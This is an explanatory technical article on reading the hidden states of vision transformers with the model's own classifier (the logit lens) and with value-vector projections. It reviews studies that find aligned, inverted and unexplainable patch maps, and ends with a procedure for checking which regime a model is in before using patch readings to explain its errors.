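# Reading the hidden states of vision transformers and using them to explain errors

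## Vision transformers, their hidden states, and what a meaning has to show

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and processes the vectors as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. The network updates its vectors in a series of stages, called blocks, before it gives an answer. The value of a vector after a given block is called a hidden state.

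A hidden state is a list of several hundred unlabeled numbers. A semantic readout is any procedure that turns such a list into something a person can understand, such as a class, a word or a picture. One reason to want readouts is to explain a network's mistakes. When a network classifies an impala as an ibex, its output doesn't show how it reached that answer. The hidden states might show where the processing went wrong, but how much we can learn from them depends on the kind of meaning the readout captures.

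### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the original design, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. From an image of 224 × 224 pixels it makes a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned matrix $W_p$ maps the flattened patch $u_i$ to a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a learned position vector $p_i$ that belongs to that place in the grid:

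$$x_i^0 = W_p\,u_i + p_i$$

The result is the starting state of a patch token. Without the position vectors, the network would have no record of where a patch came from. Even with them, it must learn the layout of the image during training, because the position vectors initially contain no information about rows and columns.

The model also adds a CLS token to the sequence, a vector that doesn't correspond to any square of the image. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every image. The sequence therefore has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, about 151,000 numbers in all, and it keeps that shape through all 12 blocks.

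Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. For token $i$ in block $b$,

$$a_i^b = \mathrm{Attention}^b\big(\mathrm{LN}(x^{b-1})\big)_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_i^b = x_i^{b-1} + a_i^b$$

$$m_i^b = \mathrm{MLP}^b\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_i^b)\big), \qquad x_i^b = \tilde{x}_i^b + m_i^b$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings a token's numbers to a common scale before a layer uses them. Information passes between tokens only in the attention layer, which has 12 heads working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$ and passed through a softmax, gives the weight $A_{ij}$. The head's result for token $i$ is the sum of all tokens' values, weighted by $A_{ij}$. A final matrix combines the results of the 12 heads into one update of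 768 numbers.

The MLP layer works on each token separately. It computes 3,072 intermediate numbers, each of which measures how strongly a learned pattern is present in the token. Each number scales its own fixed value vector, and the sum of the scaled vectors is the layer's update.

After block 12 the model reads the CLS token and ignores the rest. With $E$ for the matrix of the final classifier, which has one row of 768 numbers per class, the class scores and probabilities are

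$$s = E\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{\mathrm{cls}}^{12}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$$

Three details in the literature can cause mistakes when reimplementing this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write $E$ for the patch projection, while Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, use it for the final classifier. Vilas and colleagues also leave layer normalisation out of their equations. Finally, the number of patch tokens depends on the image size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained at 224 pixels but usually fine-tuned at 384, where the same model has 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens.

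### Comparing hidden states across depth

Both layers of a block add their output to the token and never replace it. The last state of the CLS token is therefore a sum of its starting value and 24 updates, and one can split this sum after any block $b$:

$$x_{\mathrm{cls}}^{12} = x_{\mathrm{cls}}^{b} + \sum_{k=b+1}^{12} \left(a_{\mathrm{cls}}^k + m_{\mathrm{cls}}^k\right)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel that every layer reads from and writes to. What one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer removes it. Early and late hidden states are therefore values of the same sum at different points, with the same 768 coordinates, so a tool built for one can at least be applied to the other. If each layer instead computed a new vector from scratch, coordinate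 40 in one layer would have no particular relation to coordinate 40 in the next.

The additions shape what vision transformers learn. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared all pairs of layers using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment. They found that low and high layers were much more alike in vision transformers than in ResNets, an older kind of image network. When they trained models in which one block lacked the additive path, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. Accuracy dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

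Centred kernel alignment doesn't change if all the vectors of a layer are rotated, so a high score shows that two layers arrange the images in a similar way, but not that a given direction means the same thing in both. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the statistics of hidden states in language models differ steadily more as the number of layers between them grows, which they call representational drift. The running sum makes comparison across depth possible, but how well a particular readout carries over from one block to another has to be measured.

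The CLS token and the patch tokens also change at different depths. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of what the additive path carries forward with the size of each update. In the first half of the network, the CLS token changed little while the patch tokens received large updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Since the CLS token starts out identical for every image, a poor reading from it in an early block is weak evidence that the network has missed something. The patch tokens are better to read at that depth.

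Because the final state is a sum, we can also measure how much each layer contributed to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. (Layer normalisation complicates the split, but for a given image it can be rewritten as a scaling and a shift, so the sum can still be divided by layer.) When they replaced the direct contributions of all MLP layers in the ViT-L/14 model with their averages over many images, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Accuracy also changed little when they did the same to all attention layers except the last four. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies the same split to the 384 attention heads of a CLIP model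 to find where bias enters. These figures cover only direct contributions, and an early layer that adds nothing useful to the final sum may still matter because the last four attention layers use its output.

### What the final output offers for reading

Three training methods are common in this field. The resulting models can have nearly the same architecture but give the analyst very different material to work with.

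A model trained on class labels is the most convenient case. The network learns to raise the score of the correct class, and each row of $E$ becomes a pattern for one named class. Applying $E$ to an intermediate hidden state ranks those classes at any depth. Language-model researchers call this method the logit lens. It can only rank classes that have a row in $E$, and a model with 1,000 ImageNet classes has a row for "zebra" but none for "striped". Dosovitskiy and colleagues also replaced the classifier after pretraining with a new one for the final task, so the rows of $E$ in their fine-tuned models come from the fine-tuning data.

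Some label-trained models have no CLS token and instead average the patch tokens of the last block, which changes what a patch token holds. Raghu and colleagues trained classifiers on single tokens from both kinds of model. In the averaging models, one patch token from the last block did about as well as all of them pooled. In models with a CLS token, single patch tokens did poorly, probably because each one still mainly represents its own part of the image.

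CLIP learns from captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained an image network and a text network together. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. A linear projection maps the image network's last state to a vector in a space shared by images and texts. To classify an image, one encodes a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each candidate class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. The phrase vectors are the rows of the classifier, so the analyst can choose them, and can use "striped" as well as "zebra". But the answer depends on which phrases are offered, since one of them is always closest.

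DINOv2 is trained without labels or text. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a student network and a teacher network that receive different crops of one image. The student learns to match the teacher's scores on a large set of "prototypes", and the teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. A further objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's scores for them, so training acts directly on the patch tokens of the last block. The prototypes have no names, so predicting a class requires outside labels. One can either look up the labelled images with the most similar vectors or train a linear classifier on the frozen hidden states (a linear probe). On ImageNet, a large model of this kind reached 82.0% accuracy with the lookup and 84.5% with the probe. Its successor, DINOv3 (Siméoni, 2025), is aligned with text after the main training, which restores some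 of CLIP's convenience.

Other readouts don't need a named output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports applying one method to every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained model. The method splits hidden states into learned directions, which people then label by hand. In the label-trained model, the directions ranged from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones.

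### Three claims a readout can make

Suppose a readout of some patch token in block 8 returns "zebra". That result can support three claims of different strength.

**The information is present.** The class is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the hidden state. A linear probe that succeeds on new images establishes only this, because the probe learns its own directions from labelled examples and the rest of the network may not respond to them.

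**The information is in the form the final classifier uses.** In this case, the model's own matrix $E$ ranks "zebra" high with no further training. Applying $E$ after block 8 amounts to setting all later updates to zero, as Belrose and colleagues point out. Whether that is a defect depends on the question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a study of language models, uses the method for this very reason. It aims to measure how close each hidden state is to one that yields the answer directly, and a trained readout would have obscured this by compensating for the missing layers. A failure is ambiguous, however, because intermediate states may simply be misaligned with the final matrix, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

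**The model uses the information.** Changing it inside the network changes the output. Only an intervention can show this.

If the model uses information, that information must be present, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can find. The other relations do not hold. For example, block 5 might record stripes along a direction that $E$ does not respond to, and block 9 might detect this direction and add the zebra pattern. The classifier readout would then find nothing at block 5, but erasing the stripes there would remove the zebra from the answer.

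The opposite case occurs in every model that classifies from the CLS token. The model doesn't use the patch tokens after the last block, so whatever they contain at that point cannot affect its answer. Vilas and colleagues applied the final classifier to these tokens in a ViT-B/16 and found that in 97.5% of images at least one patch token ranked the correct class first, while the model itself classified 85.7% correctly. This test is easy to pass because one token among many is enough, and without the label nobody would know which token to trust. Still, in many images that the model gets wrong, the correct class can be read from the patch tokens when the model can no longer use it. Much of that information may already be in the patch tokens one block earlier, where the CLS token can still draw on it, but this would need a separate test.

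### Where an error can come from

Vilas and colleagues show a photograph of an impala that a ViT-B/32 labels as an ibex. The model could have arrived at that label in at least four different ways.

The network may never have extracted the features that distinguish the two animals. Each patch of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, which the first matrix compresses into 768, so fine detail in the horns could be lost before the first block. Probes at every depth can test whether the information is present, though a probe may fail only because it is too weak.

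The network may also have extracted the information but not used it. For example, the patch tokens on the horns might clearly indicate an impala, while the CLS token receives almost no information from them.

In a conjunction error, the network extracts features correctly but combines them wrongly. In *Transformer Doctor*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) take the term from research on biological vision, where it describes the same kind of mistake. For the impala, this could mean that a late layer merges the shape of the horns with the texture of the ground behind them.

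Finally, the correct evidence may reach the output but be outweighed by a misleading cue, called a shortcut. If most ibexes in the training images stand on rocks, a rocky slope behind an impala can add more to the "ibex" score than the animal adds to the "impala" score. Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a test set in which the background often contradicts the kind of bird. When they removed the attention heads that respond to the background, accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 48% to 73%. Removing heads adds no information about birds, so the evidence must already have been there for the images that the model now got right.

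These cases sometimes overlap. A network that draws on background tokens by mistake may be combining information wrongly or following a shortcut, and often both descriptions fit. The cases still need different repairs. Smaller patches, for example, might help with lost detail but would not reduce a bias towards rocks.

All four histories produce the same wrong label, and finding "impala" in some patch token rules out only the first. The same reading may be just as common in images that the model classifies correctly, in which case it does not distinguish the errors. Hu and colleagues complained that work on the meaning of intermediate states had not systematically studied the mechanisms behind errors. Explaining an error requires finding something that differs between the failed case and a successful one, and showing that changing it changes the answer.

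## Reading hidden states with the model's own classifier

The classifier readout applies a model's own final classifier $E$ to its intermediate hidden states. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it for language models in 2020, calling it the logit lens, and Vilas and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers in 2023.

The method needs no extra training and only one run of the model per image. Its weakness is that training fits $E$ only to the CLS token after the last block. During training, a language model's output matrix is applied to the last state of every token, whereas $E$ in a vision transformer with a CLS token is never applied to a patch token. Whether the readout gives sensible results on patches therefore has to be checked for each model, and the results differ a great deal between models.

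### From a hidden state to a ranking of classes

To read token $i$ after block $b$:

1. Run the image through the model and store the hidden state $x_i^b$.
2. Apply the final layer normalisation, which normally comes just before the classifier.
3. Multiply by $E$, and add the classifier's bias if it has one. This gives one score per class.
4. Sort the classes by score.

$$s_i^b = E\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^b)$$

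In ViT-B/16, one image yields 197 × 12 = 2,364 rankings.

The normalisation is easy to forget, but omitting it can change the result. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) applies it whenever the model has one. Layer normalisation subtracts the token's mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and both steps can reorder the classes. It also divides the token by its overall scale, which can affect the order only through the bias.

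Vilas and colleagues summarise a ranking with a score called class identifiability. If $k$ classes score higher than the correct one, and there are $|C|$ classes in all, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

The identifiability score is 1 when the correct class ranks first, and $1 - 3/1000 = 0.997$ when it ranks fourth among 1,000 classes. Even a score of 0.95 means that 50 of the 1,000 classes rank above the correct one. A random order would average about 0.5. The score also depends on the number of classes, so fourth place among 100 gives only 0.97. It is therefore best to convert mean identifiability back into ranks before drawing conclusions from a plot of it.

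A stricter measure is the identifiability rate, the share of patch tokens that score exactly 1. With 1,000 classes, guessing would give 0.1%.

For the CLS token, the reading after the last block is the model's answer, and earlier readings show how that answer formed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) records the earliest layer at which the correct class ranks first, for every image where this happens. A class can reach first place and lose it again, so this number needs careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, makes the same point about language models, where later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer.

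Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Vision Transformers* that the readout is easy to apply to vision transformers but captures little of what they represent. A patch token may hold the colour, texture and position of a piece of fur, and the readout reduces all of it to a ranking of class names.

### What the readout showed in 2023

Vilas and colleagues tested seven models. Three were standard designs of different sizes (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16). The other four were a model fine-tuned on the 100 classes of CIFAR100, a model called MIIL whose pretraining used cleaner labels, a model with an added module that aligns intermediate tokens with the classes, and a model that averages its patch tokens and has no CLS token. The team drew five validation images at random from every class of ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the objects pixel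 by pixel.

In the last block of ViT-B/32, the model's classifier ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens. The rate was 67.04% for ViT-B/16 and 72.58% for ViT-L/16. The CIFAR100 model had the highest rate, 90.35%, though it has only 100 classes. The averaging model had the lowest, 52.09%, even though its classifier uses patch tokens during training. It uses only their average, which can yield the correct class even when many individual tokens don't.

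These numbers are high for vectors the classifier was not trained on. Mean identifiability rose with depth in all seven models, and it varied more among patch tokens than among CLS tokens.

To find out where the class information in a patch token comes from, Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different patch tokens of ViT-B/32 to zero. The identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. When they instead cut the attention between the patch tokens and the CLS token, the rate didn't change. A patch token evidently builds its class information from other patches rather than copying it from the CLS token. However, zeroing that many weights in every block puts the network into states that never occurred in training, so some of the drop could be due to general damage.

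The object outlines in ImageNet-S separate tokens on the object from tokens on the background. In ViT-B/32, the correct class appeared earlier and more strongly in the object tokens than in the background tokens. By the last block, the gap had narrowed, and the correct class ranked first in 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens.

The background rate may be high because background tokens collect class information from the object through attention, or because the pattern for a class in $E$ includes its usual surroundings. To separate these explanations, Vilas and colleagues deleted tokens from the input. Without the object tokens, 38.68% of the background tokens still ranked the correct class first. Without the background tokens, the rate for object tokens dropped from 71.91% to 44.70%. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the object's own tokens depend heavily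 on context. However, the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the gap left by a deleted object still has the object's outline, which might help the network identify the class.

These results encouraged the stronger interpretation that the readout shows where objects are in an image. In the post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Sonia Joseph showed the top class of every patch for a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The cat patches were labeled as cat and the toilet patches as toilet. Joseph described the readout as basically acting as a segmentation map, and noted that this was not an obvious result for a model trained to name one class per image. The ViT-B/32 figures give some reason for caution, because if more than half of the background tokens rank the object's class first, a map of top classes will show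 the object extending far beyond its outline.

### Value vectors: projecting weights onto classes

The readout also works on what a layer adds to a token and on the layer's fixed weights. Vilas and colleagues took this idea from research on language models.

For an MLP layer in a base model, the weighted sum of value vectors is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3072} g(x \cdot k_m + b_m)\, v_m + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

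where $g$ is a nonlinear function and the key $k_m$ is the pattern whose match sets the weight of $v_m$. Many papers drop the bias terms. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them, and an exact decomposition needs them, since $b_{\mathrm{out}}$ goes into every token whatever the image shows.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced this view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer language model. They collected the 25 pieces of text that best matched each of 160 randomly chosen keys and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, such as texts about television shows. The researchers then multiplied the value vectors by the model's output matrix to turn each into a ranking of words. In the upper layers, the top word for up to 3.5% of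 value vectors was the next word in the text that best matched the corresponding key, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In layers 1 to 10, the rate was close to zero. Geva and colleagues called it naive to assume that all layers share one space, and suggested that the lower layers might not use the space of the output matrix.

A second paper explains what such a projection measures. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed that adding $c\,v_m$ to a token multiplies the unnormalised probability of output $w$ by

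$$\exp(c\; e_w \cdot v_m)$$

with $e_w$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to $w$ and $c$ for the strength of the match. (This leaves out layer normalisation.) The product $e_w \cdot v_m$ is the same for every input, so one can list what a value vector promotes without running the model. The strength $c$ then determines how much that matters for a particular input.

The same paper included a control worth copying. Annotators looked for shared concepts among the 30 top words of each value vector, and also among the top words of random vectors with the same mean and spread. In one model, they linked 55.1% of the words to a concept for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. People often find a theme in a list of words even when there is none, so a few striking examples prove little. Single value vectors were also easier to interpret than a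 layer's total update. Raising the weights of only 10 value vectors in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, which shows that the model uses at least those 10.

A vision transformer takes image patches as input and outputs classes, so class names can describe what a value vector promotes but not what its key detects. Vilas and colleagues analysed only the value vectors and left the keys for later work.

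They extended the scheme to attention layers, which takes one more step. The 12 heads of a base model produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and each number scales one row of the layer's output matrix. These 768 rows are the value vectors. The coefficient of value vector $m$ in token $i$ is

$$c_{im} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot k_m)$$

so the pattern can be in any token $j$ that token $i$ attends to. The names invite confusion here. The vectors $k_m$ come from what the attention literature calls the value matrix, although they act as keys in this scheme.

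To measure how well a layer's value vectors fit the classes, Vilas and colleagues scaled all vectors to unit length and measured each class's similarity to the closest value vector in the layer. In deep blocks, this similarity was clearly higher than in a network with random weights. It peaked higher in MLP layers than in attention layers, though having four times as many value vectors gives an MLP layer a slight advantage.

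Some of the value vectors listed from block 11 are easy to interpret. One in ViT-B/32 promotes wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman and spider web. Another promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Others are less clear. In ViT-B/16, one vector promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran, and another promotes boathouse, paddle, water buffalo and gondola. The last four are presumably linked by water, so a value vector may stand for a setting as well as for a kind of object.

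Vilas and colleagues then checked whether these vectors are used when the model processes an image. For each token, they took the five keys that matched it most strongly and checked whether the correct class was among the top five classes of the corresponding value vectors. The share of tokens that passed peaked in the second-to-last blocks for MLP layers and in the last blocks for attention layers. In most models, it was higher for images that the model classified correctly. In the second-to-last MLP layers, the layer's top class matched the top class of at least one of the five value vectors in 50% to 70% of cases. In attention layers, it matched none of the five in more than 70% of cases, except in the CIFAR100 model. They concluded that MLP layers make strong class updates late in the network, while attention layers make weaker ones earlier and in more tokens. The averaging model showed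 little of this structure.

### Testing whether the map follows the object

Vilas and colleagues measured how high the correct class ranks within a token. To be useful as a map of an image, a class's scores must be higher on the object than on the background, which a high rank within each token doesn't guarantee. If "elephant" ranks first in every token, the identifiability rate is 100%, but the elephant scores could still be highest in the sky.

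Researchers working with CLIP had noticed maps of this kind early on. The readout applies CLIP's final projection to a patch token and measures its similarity to a phrase that names the class. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports that the resulting maps tend to highlight the background rather than the object, an effect it calls "opposite visualization". *Grounding Everything* (2023) found that in the original CLIP, background patches were always more similar to the object's name than the object's own patches were. Both papers treated this as a defect and proposed corrections.

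Schaffer and colleagues asked instead whether there was any reason to expect the maps to be the right way round. They tested 25 classifiers and 41 models of the CLIP type on PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. A token counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. For each image, $S_{\mathrm{obj}}$ is the mean score of the correct class over the object tokens and $S_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the mean over the background tokens. The result for a model is the share of images in which the object wins:

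$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\mathrm{obj}} > S_{\mathrm{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

They divide the range of $\mathcal{A}$ into equal thirds and call a model aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. They read the patch tokens after the second-to-last block in models that classify from the CLS token alone, because the patch tokens after the last block receive no training signal.

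| Model | $\mathcal{A}$ | Accuracy on the same images | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% | aligned |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% | aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% | unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% | inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% | inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – | inverted |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. The inverted ones are ordinary, accurate models. DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, yet their maps are opposite. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. The ViT-B/16 trained with SAM has the same architecture as the first model in the table and slightly higher accuracy, so an analyst could not have predicted its inversion from either.

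Differences in token length do not explain the inverted classifiers. The average scores of the correct class were negative in these classifiers, and a longer vector makes a negative score more negative, so object tokens could have scored lower just by being longer. Schaffer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cosine similarity, which ignores length. The results barely changed for DeiT-S/16, from 1.4% to 1.3%, and rose only from 6.4% to 8.4% for the SAM model, so the object tokens do point further away from their class. Another possible explanation was that some vision transformers use background patches to store information about the whole image. Adding registers, which are spare tokens for this purpose, did not make the results consistent. With registers, the large DINOv2 model fell from 63.5% to 41.1%, while the giant one rose from 75.6% to 96.8%.

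An intermediate value of $\mathcal{A}$ can also hide contrasting patterns in different groups of classes. In the last block of DINOv2-L/14, non-animal classes were aligned and animal classes were unexplainable. One block earlier, non-animal classes were unexplainable and animal classes were inverted. Results from vehicles and furniture alone would therefore have been misleading about dogs.

All 41 CLIP-type models were inverted. CLIP's training objective, which compares each image with all captions in a batch at once, might have been the cause. To test this, Schaffer and colleagues trained a model with SigLIP's objective, which judges each image-caption pair separately. It scored 22.5%, which is less extreme but still inverted. Scale doesn't help either. For B/16 CLIP models that had seen 3 billion training samples, $\mathcal{A}$ was 13.8% with a dataset of 80 million pairs and 3.5% with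 one of 2 billion.

An inverted map still carries information about where the object is, and some engineers use it. Systems that answer questions about images often discard most patch tokens to save computation. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) shows that the tokens least similar to a description cluster on the object described, while the most similar ones are scattered over the background. *AnchorPrune* (2026) compared selecting tokens by CLIP similarity with selecting them by negated similarity. With 32 tokens kept, negated similarity did better on all three reported measures, raising one score from 74.2 to 85.3. Only in the unexplainable regime does a map carry no information about the object's location, provided that regime isn't a mixture of classes.

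### The effect of the data and of the random seed

Real models differ in too many ways to show what causes a regime, so Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image was 20 × 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 × 8 pixel "object" at a random place. For classifiers, the object's pixels came from one of 10 or 20 class distributions. For CLIP-like models, each object had a matching vector in place of a caption. The models had 12 layers, and each setting was repeated with three random seeds.

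The most important factor was how strongly the object varied compared with the background noise. Classifiers tended to become aligned when the noise was much stronger than the object and inverted when the noise was much weaker. When the two were similar, most classifiers were unexplainable. CLIP-like models instead tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when the object and background were about equally strong.

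These were only tendencies. In one CLIP-like setting, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model from the same data distribution. Among the classifiers, some seeds led to different regimes for different groups of classes, much as in DINOv2-L/14. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so failed training can't explain the differences. (The team left out 11 CLIP-like runs that didn't converge.)

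The experiments show that the data can shift a model from one regime to another, but they don't predict which regime a real model will be in. A photograph has no single ratio of object to noise, and its background is usually related to the class, while the artificial noise was not. The seed result also means that a published check on one set of weights doesn't carry over to a model retrained with the same code.

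### Why training does not settle the matter

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier can fall into any of the three regimes. Their proof uses a very small transformer, and four patches are enough to see how it works.

The "image" is a row of patches. One patch, chosen at random, holds an object and the others hold noise. For a given class, the evidence $e_n$ from patch $n$ is proportional to how many times more probable the patch's content is as an object of that class than as noise. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all patches, takes the logarithm of the total $v$, and adds a constant for the class, which is set to zero here.

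The toy transformer does this with one attention layer. Each patch token starts with its evidence $e_n$ in the coordinate for the class, and the CLS token starts with 0. The attention layer adds the same amount, $\alpha v$, to every token, where $\alpha$ is a number built into the weights. After the layer, the CLS token holds $\alpha v$ and a patch token holds $e_n + \alpha v$. The classifier divides by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm:

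$$\text{CLS token: } \log v \qquad\qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \log\!\left(\frac{e_n}{\alpha} + v\right)$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels for the CLS token but not for the patches. Suppose the object patch has evidence 8 and each of three background patches has evidence 1, so $v = 11$.

| | CLS token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$: value before the classifier | 11 | 19 | 12 |
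| $\alpha = 1$: score | 2.40 | 2.94 | 2.48 |
| $\alpha = -2$: value before the classifier | −22 | −14 | −21 |
| $\alpha = -2$: score | 2.40 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| $\alpha = 100$: value before the classifier | 1100 | 1108 | 1101 |
| $\alpha = 100$: score | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.40 |

The CLS token scores $\log 11 = 2.40$ in every case, so the three models give the same answer. With $\alpha = 1$ the object patch scores highest and the map is aligned. With $\alpha = -2$ the object patch scores lowest. With $\alpha = 100$ the patches are almost indistinguishable.

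In the inverted case, $\alpha = -2$, so the attention layer writes the evidence into the CLS token as a negative number, and the classifier treats negative numbers as support for the class. A patch token also receives that negative number, but it still holds its own original evidence with a positive sign. The classifier counts this positive evidence against the class, so patches with more evidence score lower.

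The theorem covers every $\alpha > 0$, which gives aligned maps, and every $\alpha \leq -1$, which gives inverted ones. It excludes values between −1 and 0 because the logarithm may not exist. For example, $\alpha = -0.5$ would require taking the logarithm of 11 − 16 = −5 for the object patch. Both results hold on average over images, because a noise patch can by chance look more like the object than the object does. They also require the class to differ from the noise.

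Real vision transformers have no logarithm in their classifier. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm preserves the three regimes and the predicted class, and that any nonzero $\alpha$ then works. The predicted probabilities are no longer exactly optimal, but they still don't depend on $\alpha$.

All these models produce the same outputs, so a training loss computed from the outputs can't distinguish between them. If real models tend towards one regime, the cause must be something else, such as the optimiser or the data. The theorem doesn't identify this cause. The toy model has a single block and needs more coordinates than classes, while ViT-B/16 has 768 coordinates for 1,000 classes. It also reads patch tokens that no longer affect the output, whereas the main tests on real models used tokens from one block earlier, which still affect the CLS token. Schaffer and colleagues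 checked this last difference by repeating the test after the last block. Every model stayed in its regime, although the value fell from 98.4% to 93.8% for ViT-B/16 and rose from 2.0% to 14.3% for CLIP-B/16.

### What still holds of the 2023 findings

The measurements of Vilas and colleagues hold for the models they used. Schaffer and colleagues tested versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL and found all of them strongly aligned, with values between 97.5% and 98.7%. This fits the finding that object tokens lead background tokens. Schaffer and colleagues did not test the CIFAR100 model, the model with the alignment module or the averaging model.

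The broader conclusion that patch tokens in vision transformers come to resemble the pattern of their class doesn't hold in general. If Vilas and colleagues had picked DeiT-S/16 and a SAM-trained model, they might have reported that class information gathers in the background. Unless a model is known to be aligned, a low score for the correct class on an object can't show that the network failed to recognise the object. This is the most important consequence for someone studying errors, because they would look for a missing class in the object's tokens.

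Projecting value vectors is better justified when the update goes into the CLS token. Each update to this token becomes part of the sum that the classifier takes as input, so its product with $E$ is a direct contribution to the class scores, apart from layer normalisation. This holds even in the inverted toy model, where the classifier correctly treats the attention layer's negative update as support. When the same value vector is added to a patch token, later attention layers transform it before it can reach the output, so its class profile may no longer apply.

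Vilas and colleagues also argued that the readout tracks the information the model uses more closely than linear probes do. They made that comparison on ViT-B/32, an aligned model, and it would need to be repeated on an inverted one.

### Checking a new model

An analyst can find out a model's regime in an afternoon, before interpreting its patch readings. Schaffer and colleagues have released code for this that works with DINOv2, OpenCLIP models and any vision transformer in the timm library.

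1. **Collect images with outlined objects**, from classes that the model knows. With 300 images, the standard error of $\mathcal{A}$ is at most about 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell the regimes apart. Include the classes whose errors are of interest.
2. **Choose the block.** Use the second-to-last block if the classifier reads only the CLS token, and the last block if it also reads patch tokens. Then repeat the test at every block where readings are planned. In ViT-B/16 the early blocks are unexplainable even though the late ones are aligned.
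3. **Compute the scores** with the final normalisation in place, and compare $S_{\mathrm{obj}}$ with $S_{\mathrm{bg}}$ in each image. For a CLIP model, use the final projection and the similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".
4. **Break the result down** by groups of classes, and by correctly and wrongly classified images. Look at the size of the difference as well, since $\mathcal{A}$ counts a tiny lead the same as a large one.
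5. **Repeat with cosine similarity** if the scores are mostly negative.

If the model is aligned, a high score on a patch is reasonable evidence that the patch holds information in the form the classifier uses, though the model may still not use it. If the model is inverted, the negated map can help locate the object, but the class rankings of single patches are unreliable, and flipping the sign doesn't fix them. If the model is unexplainable in every group of classes, the patch tokens need a different readout. The CLS token can be read in all three cases. The result applies only to one set of weights, so the check has to be repeated after retraining or fine-tuning.

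## Training a probe on hidden states

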